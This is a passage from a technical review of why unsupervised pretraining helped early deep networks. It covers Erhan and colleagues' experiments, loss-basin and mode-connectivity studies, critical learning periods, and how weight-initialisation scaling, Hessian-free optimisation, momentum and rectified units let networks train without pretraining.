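| B | 10% | 2.30 | 95% | 0.05 |

The penalty is constant within each basin, so it affects the choice of basin but not the weight updates during fine-tuning. Drawing the starting weights from the prior and then running ordinary gradient descent is enough to account for it, and pretraining followed by fine-tuning does this.

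The account assumes that the weights stay in the basin where they start. Erhan and colleagues argued that this is likely after pretraining because larger weights push logistic units onto the curved parts of their range, which gives the objective more peaks, troughs and plateaus and makes it harder for gradient descent to move the weights far. But they used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one example at a time. They believed that the resulting small perturbations could carry the weights into a neighbouring basin early in training, while the weights are still small. Training from a random start may therefore end in a different basin from the one where it began.

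They also said that the formalisation is "just an illustration", not a literal description of how pretraining regularises. It gives no formula for the probabilities or the volumes, so nobody can calculate the penalty for a real network or use it to predict a test error.

The formula also fits both explanations equally well. With the same probabilities and penalties, pretraining in the example improves generalisation if basin B has the same training cost as A and a lower test error, and it improves optimisation if B has a lower training cost. Random initialisation also has a prior of this kind, so having one cannot be what makes pretraining useful. The generalisation explanation also requires pretraining to favour basins that do better on new data. The curves at equal training cost support this assumption for MNIST. Erhan and colleagues expected it to hold only to the extent that learning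 how the inputs vary helps to predict the labels, and they allowed that the same experiments on other data might lead to different conclusions.

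## Unlimited data and the lasting effect of the starting point

The MNIST experiments used a fixed set of images, which a large network can learn almost perfectly. Erhan and colleagues also trained networks on a stream of images that never repeated. On such a stream, training error and test error are nearly the same, so an ordinary regulariser should help little. If pretraining worked like a weight penalty, its advantage should shrink as the network saw more images.

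### Why a regulariser should stop helping

Suppose the training objective adds up the loss on *n* examples and then adds a weight penalty λ Σ*w*². Dividing by *n* gives

average loss + (λ/*n*) Σ*w*²

With 10 million examples instead of 50,000, the same penalty has 200 times less weight relative to the data. A prior over the weights loses influence in the same way, because it stays fixed as the evidence from the data grows. Erhan and colleagues confirmed this for the L1 and L2 penalties, finding that the best penalty strength on the stream of data was zero.

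A network that sees the same images many times can fit quirks that new images don't share, which opens a gap between training and test error. Training on a stream closes this gap because the network meets each image only once, so its error on the next images is already a test error. The average gradient over fresh examples also equals the gradient of the expected loss on new examples, so the updates reduce the quantity users care about rather than the loss on a fixed training set.

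### The InfiniteMNIST experiments

The stream came from InfiniteMNIST, which produces a practically endless supply of images by randomly deforming the original MNIST digits. If 10 million images came from 60,000 originals, each original would appear in about 167 versions. A low error on the stream therefore shows that a network can classify new distortions of the same handwriting, but it may do less well on digits by new writers.

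Erhan and colleagues compared networks with one and three hidden layers, either pretrained with RBMs or denoising autoencoders or started from random weights. They trained every network for 10 million updates. For the pretrained networks, the first 2.5 million updates were unsupervised and the other 7.5 million supervised, so they learned from a quarter fewer labels than the randomly initialised networks, which used labels throughout. They tracked each network's error over the most recent 100,000 images.

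The advantage of pretraining did not shrink, which they considered perhaps their most surprising finding. Without pretraining, the network with three hidden layers did worse than the one with a single layer, although overfitting in the usual sense was hardly possible. Among the three-layer networks, pretraining with denoising autoencoders worked better than pretraining with RBMs.

These results come from one arbitrarily chosen random seed. On MNIST, the test errors of deep networks without pretraining varied widely between seeds, so the comparison between one and three layers is unreliable. The advantage of pretraining appeared at both depths, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But it may not be permanent, since the networks without pretraining might have caught up in a run much longer than 10 million updates.

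Erhan and colleagues also took two trained networks with one hidden layer, one pretrained and one not, and measured their errors on the whole training stream in its original order. Both networks did best on the most recent images, and the earliest images had become almost like test images. The pretrained network had a lower error throughout the stream. In a shorter conference paper with the same title, Erhan and colleagues noted that this was true even for the latest images, which one would expect a regularised network to fit less well.

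They contrasted this with MNIST, where pretraining had raised the training cost. But that increase occurred in deeper networks. In networks with one hidden layer, pretraining had lowered the training cost on MNIST too, so this measurement doesn't show that unlimited data reversed the effect.

Partial pretraining gives better evidence of a reversal. In networks with three hidden layers, each extra pretrained layer raised the training loss on MNIST but lowered the error on the stream. Some of this difference may come from the pretraining method, which was RBMs on MNIST and denoising autoencoders on the stream. Erhan and colleagues had expected the bottom layer to matter most, but the large gain came only when they pretrained the second layer as well.

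### One result, two explanations

The generalisation explanation predicts that, when the training set is fixed, pretraining lowers test error while training error stays the same or rises. That pattern cannot occur with an endless stream of new examples, because the training objective is then the expected loss on new examples. Any lasting advantage from pretraining in that setting is by definition an optimisation advantage, whatever caused it.

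Pretraining could still help for the same reason in both settings. If it favours features that reflect how digits really vary, rather than chance details of the training images, it will lower test error on a fixed set without necessarily lowering training error. On a stream, those chance details do not recur, and only features that work on new images lower the training objective, so the same preference lowers that too. Erhan and colleagues wrote that the stream results called for "a somewhat more nuanced interpretation" of the two roles, after earlier results had pointed mainly to regularisation.

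*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) offers a way to separate effects on optimisation from effects on generalisation. It splits the test error of a network trained on fixed data into the error that the same training would reach on endless fresh data and the extra error from reusing examples. Pretraining could reduce either part, but experiments on InfiniteMNIST measure only the first. In modern settings the second part was usually small, so networks that learned quickly from fresh data also generalised well from fixed data. It was larger with few examples and no artificially altered copies, as in the MNIST experiments, so both parts may have mattered there.

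### How early examples could fix the outcome

Erhan and colleagues proposed a mechanism by which the starting point could still matter after millions of updates. A logistic unit with a small input behaves almost linearly. At an input of 0.5, its output is 0.622, and the tangent at zero gives 0.625. At an input of 4, the output is 0.982, but the tangent gives 1.5. A network with small weights is therefore close to a linear function, however many layers it has.

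As the weights grow, the network becomes more nonlinear, and gradient descent can reach fewer regions of weight space. A small change in the first examples can therefore move the network to a different basin, while the same change later probably won't. Early examples would then have a lasting influence even with unlimited data. In pretraining, these early examples are unlabelled, so the network settles in a basin suited to modelling the images.

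To test this, Erhan and colleagues divided a stream of 10 million examples into ten blocks of a million. They replaced the first block with ten different random samples, kept the other nine blocks fixed and trained a network on each version. They measured how much the ten networks' outputs varied on a fixed test set, then repeated the whole procedure for each of the other blocks. If the objective had only one basin, the first block should matter least, because later updates would gradually erase its effect.

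The early blocks influenced the final network more than most later ones. Influence rose again at the very end, which Erhan and colleagues attributed to the constant learning rate. Pretraining reduced the variation, and even the first labelled examples had less influence on a pretrained network than on one without pretraining. These results support the claim that early examples matter more, but only for networks with one hidden layer. They don't show that the networks ended in separate basins, since the networks could also have stopped at different points in one broad valley.

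In a second test, Erhan and colleagues followed 50 pretrained and 50 unpretrained networks with two hidden layers as they learned MNIST. After each training pass, they joined each network's outputs for all 10,000 test images into one long vector. Comparing the weights directly would have been misleading, since reordering the units of a hidden layer changes the weights but not the function the network computes. They then projected the output vectors into two dimensions with t-SNE, which preserves close neighbours, and Isomap, which preserves the overall layout.

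The networks with and without pretraining started in different regions and stayed apart throughout training. Within each group, the networks moved together for about seven passes and then diverged. The pretrained networks occupied a much smaller region and became more alike during training, whereas the others grew further apart. Test error improved little after the seventh pass, so the networks may have diverged partly because they had begun to overfit in different ways. The plots show clearly that pretraining led to different functions, but they cannot show whether anything prevented a network from moving between the regions.

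The learned features also suggest that fine-tuning stayed close to its starting point. After 7.5 million supervised updates on InfiniteMNIST, the first-layer features of a deep belief network looked almost the same as before, and the third layer had changed the most.

### Local minima or saddle points

According to the conference paper, a random start is very likely to fall into the basin of a poor local minimum. Four years later, Bengio co-wrote a paper questioning whether such minima are common. At a local minimum, the objective rises in every direction, while at a saddle point it rises in some directions and falls in others. As a rough illustration, if each of 20 directions were equally likely to lead up or down, the chance of all 20 leading up would be about one in a million. Networks have many thousands of directions, so by the same reasoning the chance would be far smaller.

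In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) drew on results showing that, in random functions, nearly all high-error points with zero gradient are saddle points, while local minima have errors close to the lowest possible. They found a similar pattern in small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken MNIST images and on CIFAR-10. Wide plateaus surround saddle points, so training can appear to have stopped when it is only slow.

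Erhan and colleagues had looked for saddle points by moving away from trained networks in seven gradient directions. The loss rose in each, as it would at a minimum, but a test of seven directions could easily miss a few in which it falls. Their phrase "apparent local minimum" allowed for this.

If Dauphin and colleagues are right, deep networks that failed to fit their training data before 2006 were probably stuck on plateaus more often than in poor minima. Pretraining could still help such networks by starting them beyond the plateau. This matters less for the generalisation explanation, which only requires that minima with similar training loss differ in test error.

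### Straight lines between networks

Later researchers tested for separate basins by averaging the weights of two trained networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the error barrier on the straight line between weights *W*₁ and *W*₂:

barrier = max over α of E(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½[E(*W*₁) + E(*W*₂)]

Here E is the error rate and α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected, and researchers often say that they share a basin. This differs from a basin of attraction, which depends on where gradient descent ends. Even when two networks are separated by a barrier, curved paths of low error usually connect them.

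Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, copied it, and finished training each copy with a different example order and different random image alterations. The table shows how early they could make the copies and still get linearly connected networks.

| Network | Images | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 266,000 weights | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
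| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

The four larger networks fit the idea that early examples select a region and later ones do not. The MNIST network is an exception, because example order made almost no difference to it, even from the start. This weakens the case for the mechanism, since Erhan and colleagues had also tested it on digits, though with different networks and training methods.

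Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of the starting point by training two copies of a network on the same examples in the same order. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks. The same small changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. This strongly supports the claim that training is most sensitive at the beginning. But the networks reached similar training and test performance, so a different basin need not be a better or worse one.

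Some barriers may separate networks that are the same apart from the order of their units. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, all of which compute the same function. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reordered the units of independently trained networks to match each other and then connected large ResNets with no barrier. But the method failed for narrow networks, and according to *BUMP* (2026), the first demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence mostly concerns pairs of networks. This evidence does not establish that one reordering can connect a network to all the others at once.

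*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) allowed other kinds of transformation besides reordering and found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that large language models can also be linearly connected, though results differed between two model families, Pythia and OLMo.

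Many apparently separate basins may therefore be copies of one another. This cannot explain the separation that Erhan and colleagues saw, because they compared outputs, which reordering leaves unchanged. Reordering also did not lower the barriers in Kwok and colleagues' experiment.

### Do pretrained networks share a basin?

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, studied networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned on other images, including drawings and chest X-rays. They found no performance barrier on the straight line between the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but they did find one when both networks were trained from the same random weights. On clip art, the distance between the final weights was 178 for the fine-tuned pair and 822 for the randomly initialised pair.

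This fits the claim that pretraining selects a region that fine-tuning does not leave. But the two networks in each pair started from the same pretrained weights, whereas Erhan and colleagues pretrained their 50 networks from different seeds. Networks pretrained separately might still have barriers between them.

Neyshabur and colleagues also separated faster training from better final accuracy. They cut the new images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroyed most of the shapes that pretrained features could detect. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy gain from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller. But pretrained networks learned much faster than randomly initialised ones even when the blocks were single pixels. Pretraining can evidently help optimisation just by providing weights suited to the range of pixel values, while its effect on accuracy depends more on reusable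 features.

Language models are less consistent. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models fine-tuned from the same weights could end in a few different basins, which could correspond to different ways of generalising to unfamiliar text. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning more sensitive to small changes, so more pretraining does not always tie a network more firmly to one solution. On two language tasks, the most heavily pretrained version of MultiBERT had the largest barriers.

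### Critical periods

Early training can also do lasting harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a convolutional network on blurred CIFAR-10 images, then switched to sharp ones for another 160 passes. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error could be up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. Starting with upside-down images did no lasting damage. Pure noise did less damage than blur, apparently because the network learned from blurred images to classify without fine detail.

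A fully connected network with five hidden layers showed a similar critical period on MNIST. A ResNet also showed one. Its residual connections help gradients reach the lower layers, so vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause.

Achille and colleagues agreed with Erhan and colleagues that early training matters, but doubted that a bad basin was the reason. They argued that a network should either fall into such a basin or escape it, yet final accuracy declined smoothly the longer the images stayed blurred. This objection works well if there is one good basin and one bad one, but many basins of gradually varying quality could also produce a smooth decline.

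*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) raises a more direct problem for the proposed mechanism. The units of these networks stay linear however large their weights become, but early deficits can still do permanent damage. Growing nonlinearity cannot be the cause there, so it may not be the main cause in ordinary networks either. The study attributes critical periods mainly to depth and the structure of the data.

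In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) also found lasting effects of early training, in speech recognition models that they trained on one language and then switched to another. Traces of the first language survived mainly in the lowest layers, much as the first-layer features had survived fine-tuning on InfiniteMNIST. The models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it, and this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the lowest layers.

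The order of training also matters in language models. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that training on abstract data improved later question answering when it came before ordinary language training. The gain was smaller when the abstract data came in the middle, and there was no gain on average when it came afterwards.

The effect seems to depend on how much spare capacity a model has. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters ended with a substantially higher loss on English if they had spent the first half of training on other data. The study links this to models being small relative to how much they have to learn. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that Pythia models went through the same training phases regardless of data order, and that differences in training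 stability narrowed in larger models.

These studies measure influence on the finished model, which can exist even if training can leave any basin it enters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) calls the language of basins "only an analogy" for neural networks, because random updates and changing learning rates make training more complicated than a simple descent.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives conditions under which the starting point should matter. In its mathematical model, the outcome depends on pretraining's initial weights, including their relative scale. At one extreme, fine-tuning barely changes the pretrained features, while at the other, the network learns new features and its solution no longer depends on pretraining. At intermediate scales, the network reuses pretrained features and also learns new ones.

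## Training deep networks without pretraining: the scale of the starting weights

The scale of the starting weights also largely determines whether a deep network can learn without pretraining. From 2010 onwards, researchers trained networks that had seemed to need pretraining in 2006 from random initialisation, by choosing the scale more carefully, using better optimisers or replacing the logistic function. Most of the evidence for pretraining came from comparisons with randomly initialised networks, so if those networks started from badly scaled weights, some of pretraining's apparent benefit was due to a weak baseline.

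### How each layer rescales the error signal

In backpropagation, the error signal of a unit is the slope of its curve times a weighted sum of the signals from the units it feeds. Suppose it feeds *n* units through independent random weights with an average of zero. The variances of the *n* terms then add up, which gives

Var(δ in the layer below) = *n* · Var(*w*) · slope² · Var(δ in the layer above)

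The variance here is the average squared size of the signals. The formula holds just after initialisation, when the weights do not yet depend on the data and most units have similar slopes.

Under a common rule of the time, each starting weight was drawn uniformly at random between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs to the unit. A uniform distribution between −*r* and *r* has variance *r*²/3, so these weights have variance 1/(3*n*). If all layers have the same width, *n* cancels and the factor per layer is slope²/3. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has a slope of 1 at zero, so its factor there is 1/3. The logistic function has a slope of at most ¼, so its factor is at most 1/48.

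| Units | Variance of the weights | Factor per layer | Factor over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 1/(3*n*) | 1/3 | 1/81 |
| Logistic | 1/(3*n*) | 1/48 | about 1/5,300,000 |
| Tanh | 1/*n* | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 1/*n* | 1/16 | 1/65,536 |

The typical size of the signal is the square root of its variance. In a logistic network with five hidden layers, four steps separate the top hidden layer from the bottom one, so the bottom layer's signal starts out about 2,300 times smaller than the top one's.

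Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, derived these relations for units with a slope of 1 and proposed a remedy. Signals going up through a layer keep their variance if *n*_in · Var(*w*) = 1, where *n*_in is the number of units below. Error signals coming down keep theirs if *n*_out · Var(*w*) = 1, where *n*_out is the number of units above. Both conditions can hold only if the two widths are equal, so Glorot and Bengio compromised:

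Var(*w*) = 2 / (*n*_in + *n*_out)

For layers of equal width, the new variance is 1/*n*, three times the old one, so the change only multiplies every starting weight by √3, or about 1.73.

Their measurements also complicated the usual account of vanishing gradients. The gradient for a weight is the error signal above it times the output of the unit below it. In a tanh network with the old starting weights, error signals shrink on the way down, but outputs shrink by the same factor on the way up. The gradients are therefore about equally large in every layer at the start, though adding layers makes them all smaller. During training, the lower layers soon had larger gradients than the upper ones. In a logistic network, outputs stay near ½ in every layer and don't offset the shrinking error signals, so the lower layers start with much smaller weight updates.

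### What better scaling achieved

Glorot and Bengio tested networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each on four tasks. One task, Shapeset-3×2, was to sort an endless stream of 32 × 32-pixel images, each containing one or two shapes, into nine classes. Another, Small-ImageNet, was to sort 37 × 37-pixel greyscale photographs into ten classes. They also tried the softsign activation function, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which resembles tanh but flattens out more slowly. The table gives test errors as percentages.

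| Units | Starting weights | Shapeset-3×2 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | old rule | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh | old rule | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.90 | 70.58 |
| Tanh | new rule | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
| Softsign | old rule | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
| Softsign | new rule | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.80 | 68.13 |

For tanh networks, the new starting weights cut the error on Shapeset-3×2 by more than two fifths. The training images never repeated, so the new weights must have improved optimisation. On MNIST the gain was only 12 images in 10,000, which could easily be chance. The choice of unit mattered even more than the starting weights on Shapeset-3×2. The logistic network did little better there than guessing, which would give an error of 88.9% with nine equally common classes.

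The logistic network also saturated. Very early in training, the outputs of its top hidden layer fell to almost 0, where the curve is flat and hardly any gradient gets through. A network with four hidden layers began to recover after about 100 training passes, but one with five never did. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the random lower layers initially produce features that are useless for the task, so the network learns to ignore them and relies on the output biases. The easiest way to ignore a unit is to push its output towards 0, which is the flat end of the logistic curve but the steepest part of the tanh curve. Logistic networks pretrained with RBMs did not saturate, presumably because their features were useful from the start.

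That explanation was a hypothesis, but the variance formula makes it more plausible. The differences between the outputs for different images also shrink by a factor of at least √48, or about 7, with each layer up. So the top layer of a deep logistic network at first responds almost identically to all images, and the output layer can use little except its biases.

Glorot and Bengio also ran a network on the shapes after pretraining it with denoising autoencoders. They concluded that keeping signals at a constant size removed "a good part of the discrepancy" between pretrained and purely supervised deep networks, but not all of it.

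### A weak baseline for pretraining

Erhan and colleagues used logistic units and the old starting weights in their networks without pretraining, the worst combination in Glorot and Bengio's table. It is therefore unsurprising that they failed to train five hidden layers without pretraining, and the failure is poor evidence that deep networks need it. The failure may also have depended on how long they trained. Glorot and Bengio report an error of 2.21% on MNIST for a five-layer logistic network. They chose learning rates by the error after 5 million updates on ten examples each, or about 1,000 passes through MNIST, whereas Erhan and colleagues trained for 50 passes.

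The weak baseline matters less for the evidence on generalisation. Pretraining lowered test error by 0.4 points even with a single hidden layer, where the error signal does not have to pass between hidden layers. Bad scaling also does not obviously explain why pretrained networks have a lower test cost at the same training cost. Glorot and Bengio's best five-layer networks had an error of 1.64% on MNIST, compared with 1.37% for Erhan and colleagues' networks with two pretrained layers, though the two studies differed in several other ways.

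The unpretrained baseline is a more serious concern on InfiniteMNIST, because any advantage of pretraining there is an advantage in optimisation, and badly scaled starting weights make optimisation harder. Poor scaling in the unpretrained network may explain some of the lasting benefit that Erhan and colleagues saw with three hidden layers. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because they also saw a benefit with one hidden layer.

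### Redrawing the pretrained weights

Erhan and colleagues had tested whether pretraining helped merely by giving the weights a better range of sizes. They pretrained a network and made separate histograms of the weights and biases in each layer. They then redrew every weight and bias from the matching histogram and fine-tuned the network. The new weights had the same distribution of sizes as the pretrained ones but no longer formed features. The table gives average test errors on MNIST and their standard deviations across random seeds.

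| Hidden layers | Uniform random weights | Redrawn from the histograms | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81% ± 0.07 | 1.94% ± 0.09 | 1.41% ± 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.77% ± 0.10 | 1.69% ± 0.11 | 1.37% ± 0.09 |

With two layers, the redrawn weights recovered 0.08 of the 0.40 points that pretraining gained, and Erhan and colleagues did not consider this improvement significant. With one layer, the redrawn weights made the network worse. The scale of the weights alone therefore cannot explain the benefit of pretraining in shallow networks, because most of that benefit depended on how the weights fitted together.

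But the test covered only networks with one and two hidden layers, where scale matters least because few factors are multiplied together. A network with four or five layers would have been a much better test. The histograms also may not represent a good scale. They had fat tails, meaning a few very large weights, and Erhan and colleagues noted that drawing independent weights from such a distribution might harm a deep network. Using well-scaled weights, such as Glorot and Bengio's, would have tested the scaling explanation more fairly. As Erhan and colleagues acknowledged, the result also leaves both the optimisation and generalisation explanations open, since well-arranged weights could help in either way.

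### Deep autoencoders from random weights

Deep autoencoders were the strongest evidence that pretraining helped optimisation, because in 2006 the curves autoencoder had learned only the average image without pretraining. Martens later trained the same networks on the same data from random weights, and argued that the obstacle had been the curvature of the training objective.

The objective ½(100*x*² + 0.01*y*²) is a long valley, steep across and almost flat along its floor. Gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.02, or the steps across the valley overshoot by more and more. Even at that limit, each step reduces *y* by only 0.02%, so halving it takes about 3,500 steps. Training appears to have stopped at a local minimum even though the objective could still fall a long way. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction, and reaches the bottom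 of this valley in one step.

Martens gave an example of how such valleys arise in networks. If two units in a layer have nearly identical weights, making them differ may eventually be very useful. But the gradient in that direction is close to zero, so gradient descent barely separates them. The curvature is also close to zero, so a method that divides the gradient by the curvature can take a large step.

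Newton's method itself is impractical here. The curves autoencoder has about 840,000 weights, so its matrix of curvatures would have about 700 billion entries. Hessian-free optimisation avoids storing the matrix:

1. It approximates the objective around the current weights by a quadratic function.
2. It searches for the minimum of that function by the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of the curvature matrix with one direction at a time. Each product costs about as much as computing a gradient.
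3. It moves the weights to the best point found and repeats. Martens rarely needed more than 200 rounds.

Martens also introduced a sparse initialisation, in which each unit has only 15 non-zero incoming weights, however wide the layer below. With logistic units and weights of variance 1, the factor per layer is at most 15 × (¼)² = 0.94, so the signal can cross ten layers without vanishing. Each unit also responds to a different small set of inputs, so units in the same layer are less alike.

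The table shows average squared errors per image, training error first and test error second. Martens also reran the 2006 method for much longer than Hinton and Salakhutdinov had, which improved the results on curves and digits.

| Images | Pretraining, 2006 optimiser | Random weights, Hessian-free | Pretraining, Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.74, 0.82 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.21 |
| Digits | 2.31, 2.72 | 1.64, 2.78 | 1.63, 2.46 |
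| Digits, with weight penalty | 2.07, 2.61 | 1.75, 2.55 | 1.60, 2.28 |

On the curves data, the better optimiser reduced training error far below what pretraining had achieved, and adding pretraining made no real difference to training or test error. The earlier benefit of pretraining on this data had therefore come from better optimisation.

On the digits, Hessian-free training without a weight penalty reached the same training error from random and pretrained weights, but test error was 2.46 with pretraining and 2.78 without it. This is what we would expect if pretraining helped generalisation, and a shortage of label information cannot be the cause, because the network was an autoencoder. The match in training error is less exact than it looks, because Martens used early stopping on the digits. Without early stopping, training error from random weights fell to 1.40. With the weight penalty,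 pretraining lowered both training and test error.

On the face patches, Hessian-free training from random weights reached a test error of 139. Adding a weight penalty reduced this to 122, close to the 124 that Martens lists for the 2006 method. Martens could not reproduce pretraining on that dataset, so there is no direct comparison.

### Momentum and the starting scale

Sutskever and colleagues showed that first-order methods, which use only gradients, could do nearly as well with momentum. Momentum keeps a velocity *v* that accumulates past gradients:

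*v* ← μ*v* − ε · gradient, then weights ← weights + *v*

Here ε is the learning rate and μ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old velocity kept at each step. If the gradient stays constant, the velocity builds up to 1/(1 − μ) times an ordinary step, or 100 times for μ = 0.99. The gradient keeps changing sign across a valley, so its contributions in that direction largely cancel, but they add up along the valley floor. Nesterov's version computes the gradient at the point the old velocity would carry the weights to, so it corrects overshooting sooner.

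They trained the three autoencoders with logistic units and sparse initialisation for 750,000 updates of 200 images each, and gradually raised the momentum coefficient μ. The table shows the autoencoders' training errors.

| Images | No momentum | Best ordinary momentum | Best Nesterov momentum | Hessian-free, 2010 | Hessian-free, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.074 | 0.11 | 0.058 |
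| Digits | 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 7.5 |

The 2010 runs used a weight penalty, so comparing against their figures is not quite fair. The first column probably matters most for the history of pretraining. Plain gradient descent, with well-scaled random weights and no momentum, reached a training error of 0.48 on the curves, below the 0.74 that Martens got from pretraining and the 2006 optimiser. Its error on digits was also slightly lower, at 2.1 against 2.31. However, training was very long, at about 7,500 passes through the curves, which may explain some of the improvement.

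The scale of the starting weights alone had a large effect on the curves network. Its error was 0.074 at the standard scale, 0.083 with every weight doubled and 0.35 with every weight quadrupled, but 16 with every weight halved. The variance formula explains this asymmetry quite well. Each layer multiplies the signal's variance by about 0.94 at the standard scale. Halving the weights divides this factor by four, to about 0.23, so over ten layers the variance falls to less than a millionth of its initial value. Somewhat larger weights push some units towards the flat ends of their activation functions, but leave enough gradient for training to recover.

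Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because of poor initialisation. Their results support this explanation only for how well the networks fit the training data. They published no test errors for the autoencoders and did not try training with momentum from pretrained weights, so the experiments do not show whether pretraining would still have improved generalisation.

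### Rectified units

A rectified unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 when it is active, so an error signal can pass back through many active units without the repeated factor of ¼. When the unit is inactive, its slope is 0 and it passes back no signal.

If half the units are on, the average squared slope is ½. Keeping the variance constant therefore requires *n* · Var(*w*) · ½ = 1, or a weight variance of 2/*n*. With a weight variance of 1/*n*, the signal's variance would halve at every layer and fall to about a millionth of its original value after 20 layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived starting weights specifically for rectified units and used them to train very deep networks from scratch. On ImageNet, the right class was missing from their model's top five guesses for 4.94% of images.

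In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) had already reported that deep rectifier networks could reach their best performance without pretraining when they had large labelled datasets, though they could still benefit from extra unlabelled data. Researchers found similar results in speech recognition. In *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Tóth matched the accuracy of other deep networks on TIMIT, a standard set of speech recordings, without pretraining. Networks with four or five hidden layers misrecognised about 20% of phones, the individual sounds of speech. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) trained networks without pretraining on 300 hours of telephone conversations, and found that rectified units gave a word error rate 2 percentage points lower than logistic units.

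However, pretraining remained useful for some supervised tasks. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) reports that pretraining with autoencoders had a strong effect on fully connected networks classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. It attributes this partly to better gradient flow, which suggests that pretraining can still help optimisation in networks newer than those of 2006.

Two later techniques made training less sensitive to the starting scale. Normalisation layers rescale signals inside the network throughout training, so the size of the signals depends less on the weights. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which gives the error signal a direct path past the layer. Both techniques made it practical to train much deeper networks from random weights.

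### Plain backpropagation with more images and faster hardware

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether deep networks failed with plain backpropagation or just needed more training. They used no pretraining, no convolution and no momentum. Before every pass through MNIST, they rotated, stretched, sheared and elastically distorted all the training digits, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. A graphics processor made backpropagation about 40 times faster.

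| Units in the hidden layers | Weights | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–500 | 1.34 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 1,500–1,000–500 | 3.26 million | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 2,000–1,500–1,000–500 | 6.69 million | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 2,500–2,000–1,500–1,000–500 | 12.11 million | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

Without the graphics processor, the best network would have taken about half a year to train. It made 35 mistakes, compared with 39 for a convolutional network with a pretrained first layer and 40 for one without pretraining. A difference of four or five mistakes could easily be due to chance, although Cireşan and colleagues called their result significantly better. The result is important because it showed that a plain network could match the specialised ones. Depth and size grew together in the first four networks,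 so the table doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

The nine-layer network is the most surprising, since Erhan and colleagues had failed with five. Cireşan and colleagues do not discuss the scale of their starting weights, but it was nearly ideal. They drew weights uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 and used the function 1.7159 tanh(0.6666*a*), which has a slope of 1.144 at zero. The factor per layer is

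1,000 × (0.05²/3) × 1.144² ≈ 1.09

so the variance of the error signal only about doubles between the top hidden layer and the bottom one. In a logistic network with the old rule, the same eight steps would divide it by about 28 trillion.

These networks therefore avoided both problems that pretraining might have solved. Well-scaled weights let the error signal reach the lower layers, and the distorted images greatly reduced overfitting. Because of the distortions, the results are not comparable with those on permutation-invariant MNIST. Cireşan and colleagues also did not pretrain the same networks, so pretraining might still have made them train faster or slightly more accurate.

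### Why pretrained weights can beat well-scaled ones

Constant variance preserves the size of signals only on average. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a very deep network with this property can still train slowly. They studied deep linear networks, in which each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but its error still goes through long plateaus and sudden drops when its layers are trained by gradient descent.

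The target function of a linear network splits into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, with some strength *s*. If the starting weights keep the modes from mixing, each mode develops on its own. With one hidden layer, its current strength *u* follows

τ · d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

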